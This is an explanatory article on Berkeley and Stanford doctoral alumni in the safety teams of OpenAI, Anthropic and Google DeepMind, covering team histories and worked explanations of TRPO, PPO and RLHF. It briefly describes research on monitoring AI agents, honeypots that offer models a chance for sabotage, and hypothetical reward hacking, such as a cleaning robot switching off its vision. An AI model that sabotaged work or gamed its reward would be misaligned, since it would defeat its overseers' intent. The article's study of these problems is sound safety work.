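# Berkeley and Stanford PhDs and postdocs on the safety and alignment teams of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind

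## The labs, the university groups and who counts as an alumnus

Since 2015, doctoral students and postdocs from the University of California, Berkeley, and from Stanford University have gone to work on AI safety at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. All three are frontier labs, companies that train the most capable AI models. OpenAI began in San Francisco in late 2015 as a nonprofit, with Elon Musk and Sam Altman among its founders. Google created Google DeepMind in 2023 by merging DeepMind, a London lab it had owned since 2014, with Google Brain, its AI research group in California. According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety*, Dario and Daniela Amodei started Anthropic in 2021 with several others who had left OpenAI.

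Both universities are a short drive from San Francisco, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, so proximity explains some of the movement of researchers between the universities and these two labs.

### What a safety team does

A safety team is a group inside a lab whose stated job is alignment, interpretability, safety evaluation or safeguards. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. Interpretability is the attempt to work out what a neural network computes internally. Evaluation means testing a model for dangerous abilities or bad behavior. Safeguards are the filters and monitors that run while people use the model.

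*A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (Shah and Farquhar, 2026) describes the work of Google DeepMind's AGI Safety and Alignment Team, the lab's main group for technical work on existential risk from AI. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of what people can.) Some members study chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, and have helped build monitoring for the AI agents that Google runs internally. Others work on probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations, and have helped add them to Google's defenses against misuse. Another group works on debate, in which AI systems argue opposite sides of a question so that a weaker judge can still reward the honest one. The team also turns real deployment situations into honeypots, tests that give a model an opportunity for sabotage that a well-aligned model would be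 very unlikely to take.

The theory of debate is close to complexity theory, while building a good probe is mostly machine learning engineering, so people with very different doctorates can end up on the same team.

Shah and Farquhar write that the team now also works with the teams behind Gemini, Google's main family of models, to get its methods into production. It used to stay away from Gemini's immediate priorities, partly because its members thought them a poor guide to future risks. The collaboration makes it harder to decide who counts as a member of the team, which was already unclear. In 2024, any count from 30 to 50 people was defensible. Six alumni of one university would be a fifth of a team of 30, but about an eighth of a team of 50.

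Anthropic divides the work differently. In mid-2026 Anthropic's *Research* listed five research teams: Alignment, Interpretability, Societal Impacts, Economic Research and the Frontier Red Team, which studies the implications of models for cybersecurity, biosecurity and autonomous systems. An older list, in Anthropic's *Prioritising research on risks posed by AI*, has Alignment, Interpretability and Societal Impacts alongside Assurance, Security, and Trust & Safety. At that time, Anthropic was only starting to give red-teaming its own team. Alignment, Interpretability and the Frontier Red Team are safety teams by the definition above. Economic Research is not, and Societal Impacts could be counted either way.

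OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes safety work at each stage of a model's development and use. Researchers keep the model in a sandbox (a sealed test environment) while they develop it, test its alignment and monitor it closely when staff start using it, and add protections against misuse when the public starts using it. The division of this work among OpenAI's teams has changed many times.

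### The teams by date

- 2016 to 2017: OpenAI announced Dario Amodei's arrival from Google Brain in the summer of 2016. A year later, as he told Robert Wiblin in *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world* (2017), the safety team was himself and Paul Christiano, with a third researcher due in a few weeks, at a company of about 55 people. DeepMind had a safety group too. Business Insider named Victoria Krakovna, Jan Leike and Pedro Ortega as hires.
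- 2021: Anthropic opened. Christiano left OpenAI the same year. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) credits him with leading alignment research there and with foundational work on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on a reward learned from people's comparisons of its outputs.
- July 2023: OpenAI created the Superalignment team, under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how to control AI much smarter than people. The team absorbed the existing alignment team. In OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) the company promised the effort 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years.
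- Later in 2023: Aleksander Mądry set up OpenAI's Preparedness team, which tested models for catastrophic risks. The company moved him to another role the next year, as Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Removes AI Safety Leader Mądry, a Onetime Ally of CEO Altman*.
- February 2024: Google DeepMind brought its existing teams together in a new organization, the subject of WinBuzzer's *Google DeepMind Unveils New AI Safety and Alignment Organization* (2024). In April, UKTN (2024) reported, Google moved its Responsible AI teams into Google DeepMind as well.
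- May 2024: Leike resigned and OpenAI dissolved Superalignment. He complained that his team had been short of computing power, and five people familiar with its work told Fortune (2024) the same.
- September 2024: Altman announced a Mission Alignment team with Joshua Achiam at its head.
- October 2024: Miles Brundage, who ran a team called AGI Readiness, left OpenAI, and the company reassigned his staff, according to Fortune (2024).
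- February 2026: OpenAI dissolved Mission Alignment and sent its seven employees to other teams, a story that Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* broke.
- July 2026: OpenAI put all its safety teams under Mia Glaese, as vice president of research and safety. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, counted this as the second such merger in under two years. The Financial Times then reported that OpenAI had broken up Preparedness at the end of the month. OpenAI denies it, and The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) carries both the report and the denial.

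On a strict reading of the definition, Mission Alignment wasn't a safety team. According to Platformer, its job was to promote the company's mission of making AGI benefit everyone, which is quite different from technical alignment research. Gizmodo, however, took it for a successor to Superalignment.

These teams don't last as long as a doctorate. OpenAI's Superalignment team lasted about ten months and its Mission Alignment team about seventeen. A student who started at Berkeley in autumn 2020 and finished in spring 2026 would have seen OpenAI create and dissolve both. People also leave. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists four people with senior safety, ethics or alignment roles who left that summer alone. So "she works on safety at OpenAI" means little without a date, and it is more informative to know who is on a team than what the team is called.

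### How a doctorate leads to a lab

In the United States, a doctorate in computer science or statistics usually takes five or six years. Many students start straight after a bachelor's degree. They spend the first year or two taking courses and examinations while they settle on an advisor, the professor who supervises their research. The advisor often pays the student out of research grants, strongly influences which problems the student thinks are worth working on, co-writes most of the papers, and writes the recommendation letter that helps the student get a job. The thesis is commonly a handful of those papers with an introduction.

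Students have more free time in the summer, and those in machine learning often spend one or more summers as interns at a company, where they have colleagues and computing power that the university can't match. An internship that goes well can lead to a job offer, and some students join the company without finishing their degrees.

After the thesis, PhD graduates usually take a postdoc (a temporary research job under a professor), a faculty post or a job in industry. AI students have shifted strongly towards industry. The Stanford AI Lab keeps a page where students close to graduating say what work they want. Of the eleven students on one version of the page, ten wanted to be research scientists (the usual title for a PhD-level researcher at a company), four would consider a faculty post, and one would consider a postdoc. The sample is small and self-selected, but it leans clearly towards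 industry. Only one of the eleven mentioned safety in describing their research.

The labs have not insisted on a background in safety, so that last detail matters less than it might seem. In the summary of his 2017 interview with Amodei, Wiblin calls a PhD in machine learning the most natural way into the field, though Amodei himself came from physics, with a doctorate from Princeton. Six years later, when OpenAI was recruiting for Superalignment, it described alignment as fundamentally a machine learning problem and asked for experts who had never worked on alignment. These teams therefore hire from a much wider pool than students who wrote theses on safety, one that includes Berkeley roboticists and Stanford statisticians.

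### The groups at Berkeley and Stanford

Berkeley Artificial Intelligence Research (BAIR) brings together Berkeley's AI faculty and students, most of them in the department of electrical engineering and computer sciences. Safety is one of many subjects they study. When BAIR introduced its PhD class of 2026, it listed subjects from robotics and computer vision to AI safety and health care, and said the graduates were going to universities, industry labs and their own startups.

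The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) is far smaller and was set up to work on safety. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor with a Stanford doctorate, founded it in 2016. Being affiliated with CHAI does not always mean being affiliated with Berkeley. CHAI's *Our People* lists professors at Cornell, Michigan and Princeton among its faculty. Not all CHAI alumni go to the big labs. Adam Gleave, a doctoral student there from 2017 to 2023, founded FAR AI, an independent safety research organization.

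Stanford's counterpart to BAIR is the Stanford Artificial Intelligence Laboratory (SAIL), which has existed in some form since the 1960s. It overlaps with the Stanford NLP Group, whose professors include Dan Jurafsky and Percy Liang. NLP is natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language. Once language models became the center of the industry, the group's students were working on the same technology that the labs sell.

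Statistics is a separate department at each university and awards its own doctorate. Berkeley's department shares several professors with computer science, including Jacob Steinhardt, who works on making machine learning systems robust. Stanford's has similar ties to computer science and electrical engineering. A student in either department can write a whole thesis on neural networks, so a search limited to computer science degrees would miss that student.

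### Who counts as an alumnus

An alumnus here is someone who finished a doctorate at Berkeley or Stanford, began one there and left, or held a postdoc there. Each group has its own tally. A bachelor's degree alone does not count. Both universities have large numbers of undergraduates, many of whom never do research under a professor, and counting them would raise the totals but show little about where the labs' researchers learned to do research.

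Anca Dragan is a Berkeley professor who helped to found BAIR and is on CHAI's faculty, and in 2024 she was running Google DeepMind's entire AI Safety and Alignment organization. Her doctorate, in robotics, is from Carnegie Mellon, so by the rule above she is not a Berkeley alumna. She would count if the rule covered people who came from Berkeley rather than people who trained there. She belongs among the advisors, since any of her doctoral students who joined a lab would count as Berkeley alumni.

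Including postdocs means that adding the Berkeley and Stanford totals can count the same person twice. Ben Plaut earned his doctorate at Stanford under Ashish Goel, then became a postdoc with Russell at CHAI. If he joined a lab's safety team, he would correctly appear in both totals, as a Stanford PhD graduate and as a Berkeley postdoc.

Unfinished doctorates are the hardest to identify. A student who leaves after three years often does so with a master's degree, and a résumé may then list only that degree, without mentioning the research or the advisor. Leaving these people out would understate what the universities supplied, but grouping them with the graduates would hide the fact that a lab hired them away before they finished.

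These tallies are meant to show what share of the early safety teams came through Berkeley or Stanford, and which advisors trained the people who did.

The share used here is the team share, the fraction of a safety team that came from a given university. People often confuse it with the graduate share, the fraction of a university group's graduates who went to a frontier lab or its safety team. The two can differ greatly. If three of the six people on a safety team are alumni of a department that produced 300 doctorates over the same years, the department's team share is 50 percent and its graduate share for that team is 1 percent.

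The alumni share of early teams also changes sharply because the teams were tiny. When OpenAI's team had two members, each was half of it. For later, larger teams, the usual substitute for a staff list is an author count, which is an estimate based on the names on a team's papers and has its own errors.

Advisors are easier to trace because a thesis normally names them, but a student can have more than one. Some of the eleven Stanford students looking for work had two advisors. One was working under both Liang and Jurafsky and would rightly appear on both professors' lists.

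## Berkeley reinforcement learning researchers at OpenAI's start, 2015 to 2017

Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever announced OpenAI in a post on December 11, 2015. The post listed a staff of nine: Sutskever as research director, Brockman as chief technology officer, and seven other founding members (OpenAI, 2015). Sam Altman and Elon Musk were co-chairs, and five outsiders had agreed to advise.

Five of the nine were AI researchers who had a doctorate or were close to one.

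| Researcher | University and year of thesis | Advisor |
|---|---|---|
| Ilya Sutskever | Toronto, 2013 | Geoffrey Hinton |
| John Schulman | Berkeley, 2016 | Pieter Abbeel |
| Andrej Karpathy | Stanford, 2016 | Fei-Fei Li |
| Durk Kingma | Amsterdam, 2017 | Max Welling |
| Wojciech Zaremba | New York University, 2016 | Yann LeCun and Rob Fergus |

The other four were mainly engineers. One of them, Trevor Blackwell, had a Harvard doctorate, but in computer systems.

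OpenAI was hiring people at the end of their PhDs, before they had settled elsewhere. Only Sutskever had finished his thesis before OpenAI was founded. Zaremba had interned at Nvidia, Google and Meta but was still a student when rival companies started bidding for him, according to *Only 4 of OpenAI's 11 Founders Are Still With the Company* (2024). He later called the money "borderline crazy".

Schulman was the only Berkeley alumnus among the five founding research staff, and Karpathy came from Stanford. Sutskever also counts toward Stanford under the counting rule, which includes postdocs of any length, because he spent about two months of 2012 as a postdoc in Andrew Ng's group there. But two months can't have shaped him the way his years with Hinton did, so two of five is a fairer figure for the two universities together than three of five.

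The advisers look much more like a Bay Area group. Abbeel was a Berkeley professor, and Sergey Levine, his former postdoc, was about to join the faculty there. Both had Stanford doctorates, Abbeel's under Ng and Levine's under Vladlen Koltun. Vishal Sikka, who ran Infosys, one of OpenAI's donors, also had a Stanford doctorate. The remaining two, Yoshua Bengio and Alan Kay, had studied at McGill and Utah respectively. The share excludes advisers because they are not staff, though Abbeel became an important route into the company.

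### Arrivals from Abbeel's group

Abbeel has directed Berkeley's Robot Learning Lab since 2008. According to the University of Hong Kong's profile *Pieter Abbeel*, he works on robots that learn from people, learn by their own trial and error, and get better at learning through practice. Learning by trial and error is called reinforcement learning. The program acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts itself to get more reward.

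In spring 2016 Abbeel took leave from Berkeley to work at OpenAI full-time. OpenAI said he would try to combine reinforcement learning with unsupervised learning, which finds structure in unlabeled data. Two of his doctoral students, Rocky Duan and Peter Chen, joined him there that summer. They had already founded a startup together, and Duan had recently been a teaching assistant on Berkeley's deep reinforcement learning course, as OpenAI noted when it welcomed them.

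By early 2017 OpenAI had 45 people, and its *Team update* named Duan and Chen among the former interns who had become full-time employees. The others included Jonathan Ho, who later finished a Berkeley doctorate under Abbeel, and Paul Christiano, who came from Berkeley's theory group and worked on safety.

Several other arrivals had Berkeley connections but don't count as alumni under the rule used here. Rein Houthooft had worked with Abbeel's group, but his doctorate was from Ghent. Aleks Kamko was a recent Berkeley graduate who had taught undergraduate courses there, but there is no sign of a doctorate. Jie Tang is harder to place. According to an earlier OpenAI update, he had worked on autonomous helicopters and StarCraft bots in Abbeel's lab before spending almost five years at Dropbox. In 2010 he and Abbeel had published a paper on the mathematics behind policy gradients, which is doctoral-level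 research, but he is not counted here because there is no evidence that he had enrolled for a doctorate.

Joshua Achiam, another of Abbeel's doctoral students, arrived as an intern in summer 2017 and became a full-time employee that December.

Abbeel's best-known papers show how closely his lab and OpenAI overlapped. The Canadian research organization CIFAR lists five from 2015 to 2017 in its profile *Pieter Abbeel*, on trust regions, generative models, imitation, fast adaptation, and moving skills from simulation to real robots. The first authors were Schulman, Chen, Duan, Chelsea Finn and Josh Tobin, all of whom except Finn worked at OpenAI.

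Most of the Berkeley researchers did not intend to work on safety. In autumn 2017 Abbeel, Chen and Duan left to start Embodied Intelligence, later renamed Covariant, which built software for robots that pick goods in warehouses. Amazon hired all three in August 2024. Of the four people from Abbeel's group whose moves are best documented (Abbeel himself, Duan, Chen and Achiam), only Achiam had a job in safety research.

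### Did Berkeley staff OpenAI?

Berkeley supplied one in five of OpenAI's founding researchers, as many as Toronto or Amsterdam. In early 2017, at least five of OpenAI's 45 employees, or 11 percent, were Berkeley doctoral students (Schulman, Duan, Chen, Ho and Christiano). The true share is probably higher, since the updates don't give everyone's education. It would be higher again among researchers alone, because the 45 included engineers and other staff.

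The claim is much more plausible for reinforcement learning, where OpenAI had hired the professor and several of his strongest students at once.

OpenAI's early reinforcement learning group was not a safety team. The company's founding announcement included one sentence about how much damage AI could do "if built or used incorrectly", but named nobody to work on preventing it. Schulman was hired to make learning algorithms work. Karpathy, a computer vision researcher, left in 2017 to run AI at Tesla, returned in 2023 and left again in 2024. He did not join a safety team during either period at OpenAI.

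Some of these researchers also contributed to safety research. Schulman and five others wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), which set out practical research problems such as stopping a system from gaming its reward. Duan and Abbeel co-wrote a 2017 paper showing that tiny changes to an image can make a game-playing network play badly. These papers were side projects for people who mainly worked in other areas, so counting them as safety staff would inflate Berkeley's share of the early safety teams.

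The larger contribution was a training method that Schulman had mostly developed at Berkeley. OpenAI later used a method derived from it to train language models on human feedback.

### The policy gradient

In reinforcement learning, a policy is the rule that chooses actions. Here it is a neural network that takes a situation s and assigns a probability π(a|s) to each possible action a. The network has adjustable parameters θ, which training should change to increase the average reward J.

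The difficulty is that there is usually no formula linking the reward to θ. A simulated robot falls over or it doesn't, and nobody can differentiate a fall. The policy gradient gets around this with a line of calculus. For a single decision, in which action a earns reward R(a), the average reward is

J(θ) = Σ π(a|s) R(a)

where the sum runs over all the actions. Only the probabilities depend on θ. The derivative of a probability is the probability times the derivative of its logarithm, so

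∇J(θ) = Σ π(a|s) ∇log π(a|s) R(a) = E[∇log π(a|s) R(a)]

The symbol ∇ stands for the direction in which to change θ for the fastest increase, and E stands for an average over the actions the policy takes. A program can estimate that average by acting many times. Under this rule, the program tries actions and then makes each one more likely in proportion to the reward that followed.

In practice, researchers replace R with the advantage, A, which is how much better an action turned out than the policy's average result from the same situation. This makes the estimate far less noisy without biasing it. If an action earns 10 points where the policy averages 12, its advantage is −2, so training makes that action less likely.

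None of this came from Berkeley. Ronald Williams published the basic method in 1992.

### The trust region

The gradient gives the direction of an update, but the programmer still has to choose its size. In ordinary machine learning, too large an update does limited harm because the training data stay the same and the next update can correct it. In reinforcement learning, the policy collects its own data, so after one bad update a walking robot may fall over immediately every time and collect only data about falling.

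*Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2015), usually shortened to TRPO, was the Berkeley answer. Its authors were Schulman, Levine, Philipp Moritz, Michael Jordan and Abbeel, three of whom appear in OpenAI's founding announcement later that year. The method uses the ratio between an action's probability under the new policy and its probability under the old one:

r = π_new(a|s) / π_old(a|s)

The ratio corrects for the fact that the old policy collected the data. If the new policy would take an action twice as often, that action counts double. Each update then solves a constrained problem:

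maximize E[r × A], while keeping the average KL(π_old, π_new) ≤ δ

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are and is zero when they are identical. The limit δ defines the trust region, the set of policies close enough to the old one that the old data are still a reasonable guide. In most of the experiments, Schulman and his co-authors set δ to 0.01, which allows only a small change in behavior at each update.

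"Trust Region Policy Optimization" proves that a method related to its algorithm, TRPO, never makes the policy worse. That method subtracts a penalty for moving away from the old policy. The penalty the theory requires is so large that learning would be very slow, so TRPO instead uses a fixed limit on how far each update can move the policy, plus some approximations. The proof motivates TRPO but doesn't strictly cover it. The evidence that TRPO works is experimental. It taught simulated robots to swim, hop and walk, and it learned Atari games from the screen image, with little adjustment between tasks.

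TRPO is awkward to run, though. Each update requires estimating how the KL divergence curves as the parameters change, approximately solving a large system of equations, and then searching along the resulting direction for a step that keeps the divergence within the limit.

### PPO and its clipped objective

In July 2017 Schulman and four OpenAI colleagues published *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, or PPO. Their aim was to keep most of TRPO's stability while using only ordinary gradient steps. They dropped the constraint and put a limit inside the objective itself:

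L = E[min(r × A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A)]

The clip function leaves r unchanged if it is between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, and otherwise moves it to the nearer end of that range. With ε at 0.2, the value that did best in their tests, the range is 0.8 to 1.2. The objective takes the smaller of the two products.

Suppose the old policy took an action with probability 0.40. The table gives the objective for that action in four cases.

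| Advantage | New probability | Ratio r | r × A | Clipped r × A | Objective | Effect on the next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | 0.44 | 1.1 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.2 | Raises the probability |
| +2 | 0.60 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 2.4 | 2.4 | None |
| −2 | 0.20 | 0.5 | −1.0 | −1.6 | −1.6 | None |
| −2 | 0.60 | 1.5 | −3.0 | −2.4 | −3.0 | Lowers the probability |

The objective gives no incentive to raise a good action's probability above 0.48, which is 1.2 times 0.40, or to lower a bad action's probability below 0.32. In the last row, a bad action has become more likely, perhaps as a side effect of changes elsewhere in the network. The minimum selects the unclipped product in this case, so the objective still pushes the probability back down. The formula needs the minimum because clipping alone would also remove this correction.

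PPO's clip limits policy changes less strictly than TRPO does. It removes the benefit of moving the policy beyond a set range, but the policy can still move beyond it because all actions share the same parameters, so an update that helps one action can shift another well outside the range. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) found in *Implementation Matters in Deep RL* that most of PPO's advantage over TRPO came from small coding choices, such as how the program scales rewards, rather than from the clip. The clip probably gets too much credit, though there is little doubt that PPO as a whole works well in practice.

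Schulman was the only one of PPO's five authors who had studied at Berkeley. Prafulla Dhariwal had come to OpenAI as an MIT undergraduate, and Alec Radford had no doctorate. Schulman brought the idea of limiting each update from Berkeley to OpenAI, where colleagues with different educations helped turn it into a tool that others could use.

### Why early RLHF used PPO

In RLHF, a second network called the reward model supplies the learned reward, and any reinforcement learning algorithm could then train the main model to score well on it. In 2017, Christiano and his co-authors used TRPO to train simulated robots from human comparisons, and a different algorithm for Atari games. OpenAI used PPO in its first RLHF experiments on language models, in 2019, and again for InstructGPT, the 2022 predecessor of ChatGPT. Schulman co-wrote the InstructGPT paper.

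In a language model, the situation is the text so far and the action is the next token, a word or part of a word. PPO suited this because generating text from a large model is slow, and PPO can take several gradient steps on each batch before the batch becomes too stale to use. It also needs only the optimizers that engineers already use for big networks, whereas TRPO's curvature calculations get cumbersome at that scale. It may have mattered as much that PPO was already OpenAI's default and that its author worked there.

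OpenAI added a second restraint for language models. It subtracted a penalty from the reward as the model drifted away from the one it started with:

reward = score − β × log(π_new / π_original)

Here β sets the strength of the penalty. The clip limits how much the model changes in one update, while the penalty limits how much it changes over all of training. Without the penalty, the model can learn to produce strange text that the reward model scores highly but people dislike. The penalty is therefore partly an alignment measure, though it has the same mathematical form as the distance in TRPO.

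PPO is no longer almost the only method in use. It takes a lot of computing resources because a standard setup holds four networks: the model in training, a frozen copy of the original, the reward model, and one that estimates the average result used to compute the advantage. Direct preference optimization, which Stanford researchers published in 2023, trains the model directly on the human comparisons, without a reward model or reinforcement learning. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese lab DeepSeek introduced in 2024, drops only the fourth network. It generates several answers to each question and compares them with each other. If two of four answers are right and score 1, and the other two are wrong and score 0, the average and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the right answers get an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones −1.

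GRPO keeps PPO's ratio and clip, and DeepSeek used it to train its reasoning model R1. Much of this newer training also uses rewards that a computer can check, such as whether a program passes its tests, instead of predictions of what people prefer. Frontier labs rarely publish the exact optimizer behind their latest models, so it is hard to say how much of PPO they still use. In published research, the ratio from Schulman's Berkeley work is still widely used.

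### Schulman's path into alignment

Schulman stayed at OpenAI for almost nine years. He ran its reinforcement learning research and led the team that turned its language models into ChatGPT. He did not lead a safety team until May 2024, when Leike resigned and Schulman became head of alignment science. Later that month he joined the company's new safety committee.

Schulman left for Anthropic in August 2024, saying that he wanted to concentrate on alignment and return to hands-on technical work. Fortune reported that month that about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had worked on AGI safety at OpenAI remained. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, attributed the departures to people "sort of individually giving up". Schulman said that a lack of support for alignment research was not his reason for leaving. A departing co-founder has reasons to be polite, but he moved directly to another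 alignment job, which suggests he had not given up on the field.

He stayed at Anthropic for about six months. In February 2025 he became chief scientist of Thinking Machines Lab, a startup founded by OpenAI's former technology chief, Mira Murati. He was still there in July 2026, when the lab released a 975-billion-parameter model whose weights anyone can download and described it in *Inkling* (2026).

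Schulman should therefore be included in a count of safety staff at OpenAI in June 2024 or at Anthropic in December 2024, but not in a count at either company two years earlier or later. A tally of everyone who ever worked on safety at a frontier lab would count him twice for Berkeley.

### Achiam, from safe exploration to chief futurist

Achiam had been working on safety before he arrived. At Berkeley he studied safe exploration, the problem of letting a system learn by trial and error without making disastrous errors along the way. His *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017), written with Abbeel and two others, builds directly on TRPO. It keeps the trust region and adds a second limit, on the expected amount of harm:

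maximize E[r × A], with KL ≤ δ and expected cost ≤ d

In one experiment, a simulated robot earned rewards for collecting apples and had a separate limit on how much it could touch bombs. The limit lets a programmer state the acceptable amount of harm directly. A programmer could instead subtract points for each bomb, but would have to guess how many, and if the guess is too low, the robot will touch bombs to get more apples. The method only approximately respects the limit during training, and somebody still has to define and measure the harm, which is easy for bombs in a simulator but hard for most things that people worry about.

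At OpenAI he kept working on safe exploration and wrote *Spinning Up in Deep RL*, a free course, with code, that taught policy gradients, TRPO and PPO to many people outside universities. He had joined OpenAI before finishing his doctorate in 2021.

At a 2018 meeting, Achiam asked Musk whether building AGI at Tesla would come at the expense of safety, and Musk called him a jackass. Achiam recounted the exchange in 2026 at the trial of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Colleagues, including some who later founded Anthropic, had given him a golden donkey trophy urging him to keep speaking up, according to 徐 (2026), in *OpenAI权力洗牌*, a Chinese account of his career.

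His later roles moved away from technical safety. After Mission Alignment closed in February 2026, he became the company's chief futurist, thinking about how AI affects society, the economy and national security. In early July 2026 he announced that he would leave at the end of the month, 吕 (2026) reported in *OpenAI首席未来学家宣布离职，商业化与安全路线裂痕加剧* for the business outlet Yicai. Axios listed him among the company's departures in August.

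吕 treats Achiam's futurist job as a demotion that took away his say over product launches. That fits poorly with Platformer's description of his old team's role as promotional. Achiam gave no single reason for leaving. He said he had thought about it for a long time, and that it now seemed possible to pursue the same mission outside a frontier lab.

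## Who staffed the first safety teams at OpenAI, Google Brain and DeepMind, 2016 to 2020

The first safety teams were so small that the author lists of two papers include many of the people who worked on them. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", which Schulman helped to write, set out a list of safety problems in June 2016. "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" showed in June 2017 that RLHF could train modern neural networks. The author lists are only a rough guide to the teams because some authors were students or had other jobs, and including them makes a large difference to the count for 2016.

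### Concrete Problems in AI Safety

Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, described five ways in which a machine learning system could cause an accident. By an accident they meant that a designer had some task in mind and the system did something harmful and unexpected instead. Much of the public discussion at the time was about superintelligence. The authors thought researchers could make progress without such extreme scenarios, on problems that were ready for experiments. They illustrated each one with an imaginary robot that cleans offices:

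- **Side effects:** the robot knocks over a vase because that lets it clean faster, and its reward ignores vases.
- **Reward hacking:** a robot that earns reward for seeing no mess switches off its own vision.
- **Scalable oversight:** the robot should throw out candy wrappers and keep cellphones, but it can't ask a person about every object it finds.
- **Safe exploration:** the robot should experiment with ways of mopping without ever putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet.
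- **Distributional shift:** habits that the robot learned in an office may be dangerous in a factory.

Simple ways to prevent side effects tend to fail. If a programmer penalized any change to the room, the robot would also try to stop other people from changing things. Comparing the room with how it would look if the robot had done nothing works better, but if the robot is carrying a heavy box, doing nothing could mean dropping it.

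The six authors had very different educations.

| Author | Post in June 2016 | Education | Counts toward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Google Brain | Princeton doctorate in physics, then a postdoc at Stanford's medical school | Stanford (postdoc) |
| Chris Olah | Google Brain | No degree | Neither |
| Jacob Steinhardt | Stanford doctoral student | Stanford doctorate in computer science, 2018 | Stanford (doctorate) |
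| Paul Christiano | Berkeley doctoral student | Berkeley doctorate in computer science, 2017 | Berkeley (doctorate) |
| John Schulman | OpenAI | Berkeley doctorate, 2016 | Berkeley (doctorate) |
| Dandelion Mané | Google Brain | No doctorate or postdoc confirmed | Neither |

Four of the six count as alumni. Two earned doctorates at Berkeley, one earned a doctorate at Stanford, and one was a postdoc at Stanford. Nobody on the list is known to have left a doctorate unfinished at either university.

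That two-thirds share overstates how many researchers the two universities had supplied to the labs. Olah (2016), in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, called the paper a collaboration among scientists at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, but Stanford and Berkeley each contributed only one doctoral student. Two of the four authors who worked at a lab were alumni, and one of them, Schulman, wasn't on a safety team. Google Brain led the project, and Amodei was the only alumnus among its three authors.

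Dario Amodei is included because of his postdoc in biology at Stanford, where he had also been an undergraduate. His Princeton thesis was on the collective behavior of biological neural circuits, according to the Hertz Foundation's *Dario Amodei, PhD*. As a postdoc, he used mass spectrometry, which identifies molecules by their mass, to study the proteins in cells and look for signs of cancer. He later worked on artificial neural networks in industry and was the first author of a paper on speech recognition before he joined Google Brain. He moved to OpenAI in the summer of 2016.

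Olah had left university to help defend an acquaintance against criminal charges. 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organization that later interviewed him, calls the charges bogus. He then received a Thiel Fellowship, which supports people under 20 and gave him $100,000 and two years to work on whatever he liked. He studied machine learning on his own and joined Google Brain as an intern.

The five problems in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* became a standard way of dividing up the field, but the paper also drew criticism for what it left out. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) matches three of the five to real systems and looks for difficulties that the original definitions miss.

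### The 2017 paper on human preferences

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues worked on a problem close to scalable oversight. It is hard to write a formula that rewards a robot for scrambling an egg well, but most people could watch two attempts and pick the better one. Reinforcement learning can need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, which is too much for anyone to watch, so the researchers trained a reward model to predict which behavior people would prefer.

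Six people wrote the paper. Christiano and Amodei were at OpenAI, Jan Leike, Miljan Martic and Shane Legg were at DeepMind, and Tom Brown was at Google Brain. Christiano counts as a Berkeley alumnus, and Amodei counts as a Stanford one because he was a postdoc there. Leike's doctorate is from the Australian National University. The other three have no confirmed doctorate or postdoc at Berkeley or Stanford, so at least two of the six were alumni.

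The method has three parts, which run at the same time:

1. The policy acts in a game or simulator. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to earn more of the predicted reward.
2. The software picks pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, from recordings of the policy. A person watches both and marks the better one or calls it a tie. If the person can't compare them, the software discards the pair.
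3. The software adjusts the reward model to fit all the comparisons that people have made so far.

To fit the reward model, the software needs a rule that turns predicted rewards into a predicted choice. Let R_A be the sum of the predicted rewards over every step of clip A, and R_B the same for clip B. Then

P(person prefers A) = exp(R_A) / (exp(R_A) + exp(R_B))

This is the Bradley-Terry model, published in 1952. Chess ratings work similarly, with the gap between two players' ratings determining the chance that one beats the other.

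Suppose clips A and B each have three steps. The reward model gives A's steps rewards of 0.5, 1.0 and 0.5, a total of 2, and B's steps rewards of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, a total of 1. The predicted chance that a person prefers A is e² / (e² + e¹), or 7.39 / 10.11, which is about 73 percent.

Now the person chooses B. The loss, or penalty for a prediction, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual choice. Here that is −ln(0.27), or about 1.31. If the person had chosen A, the loss would have been 0.31. Training reduces the loss by raising the predicted reward for what happens in B and lowering it for what happens in A. If the totals become 1.4 for A and 1.6 for B, the model gives B a 55 percent chance and the loss falls to 0.60. The policy is then rewarded slightly more for behaving as it did in clip B.

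Only the difference between the totals affects the prediction, so adding 10 to both would change nothing. The software therefore rescales the rewards to average zero before the policy uses them. People also make mistakes, so the model includes a 10 percent chance that a person answers at random. In the example, this lowers the prediction from 73 percent to 71 percent. It also caps the predicted probability of any choice at 95 percent.

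### How much human feedback it took

With 700 human comparisons per task, the method nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward on eight simulated robot tasks. With 5,500 comparisons per game, it learned most of seven Atari games fairly well, but it never got past the first level of Q*bert. Contractors made most of the comparisons, typically in three to five seconds each, so each task took between 30 minutes and five hours of human time.

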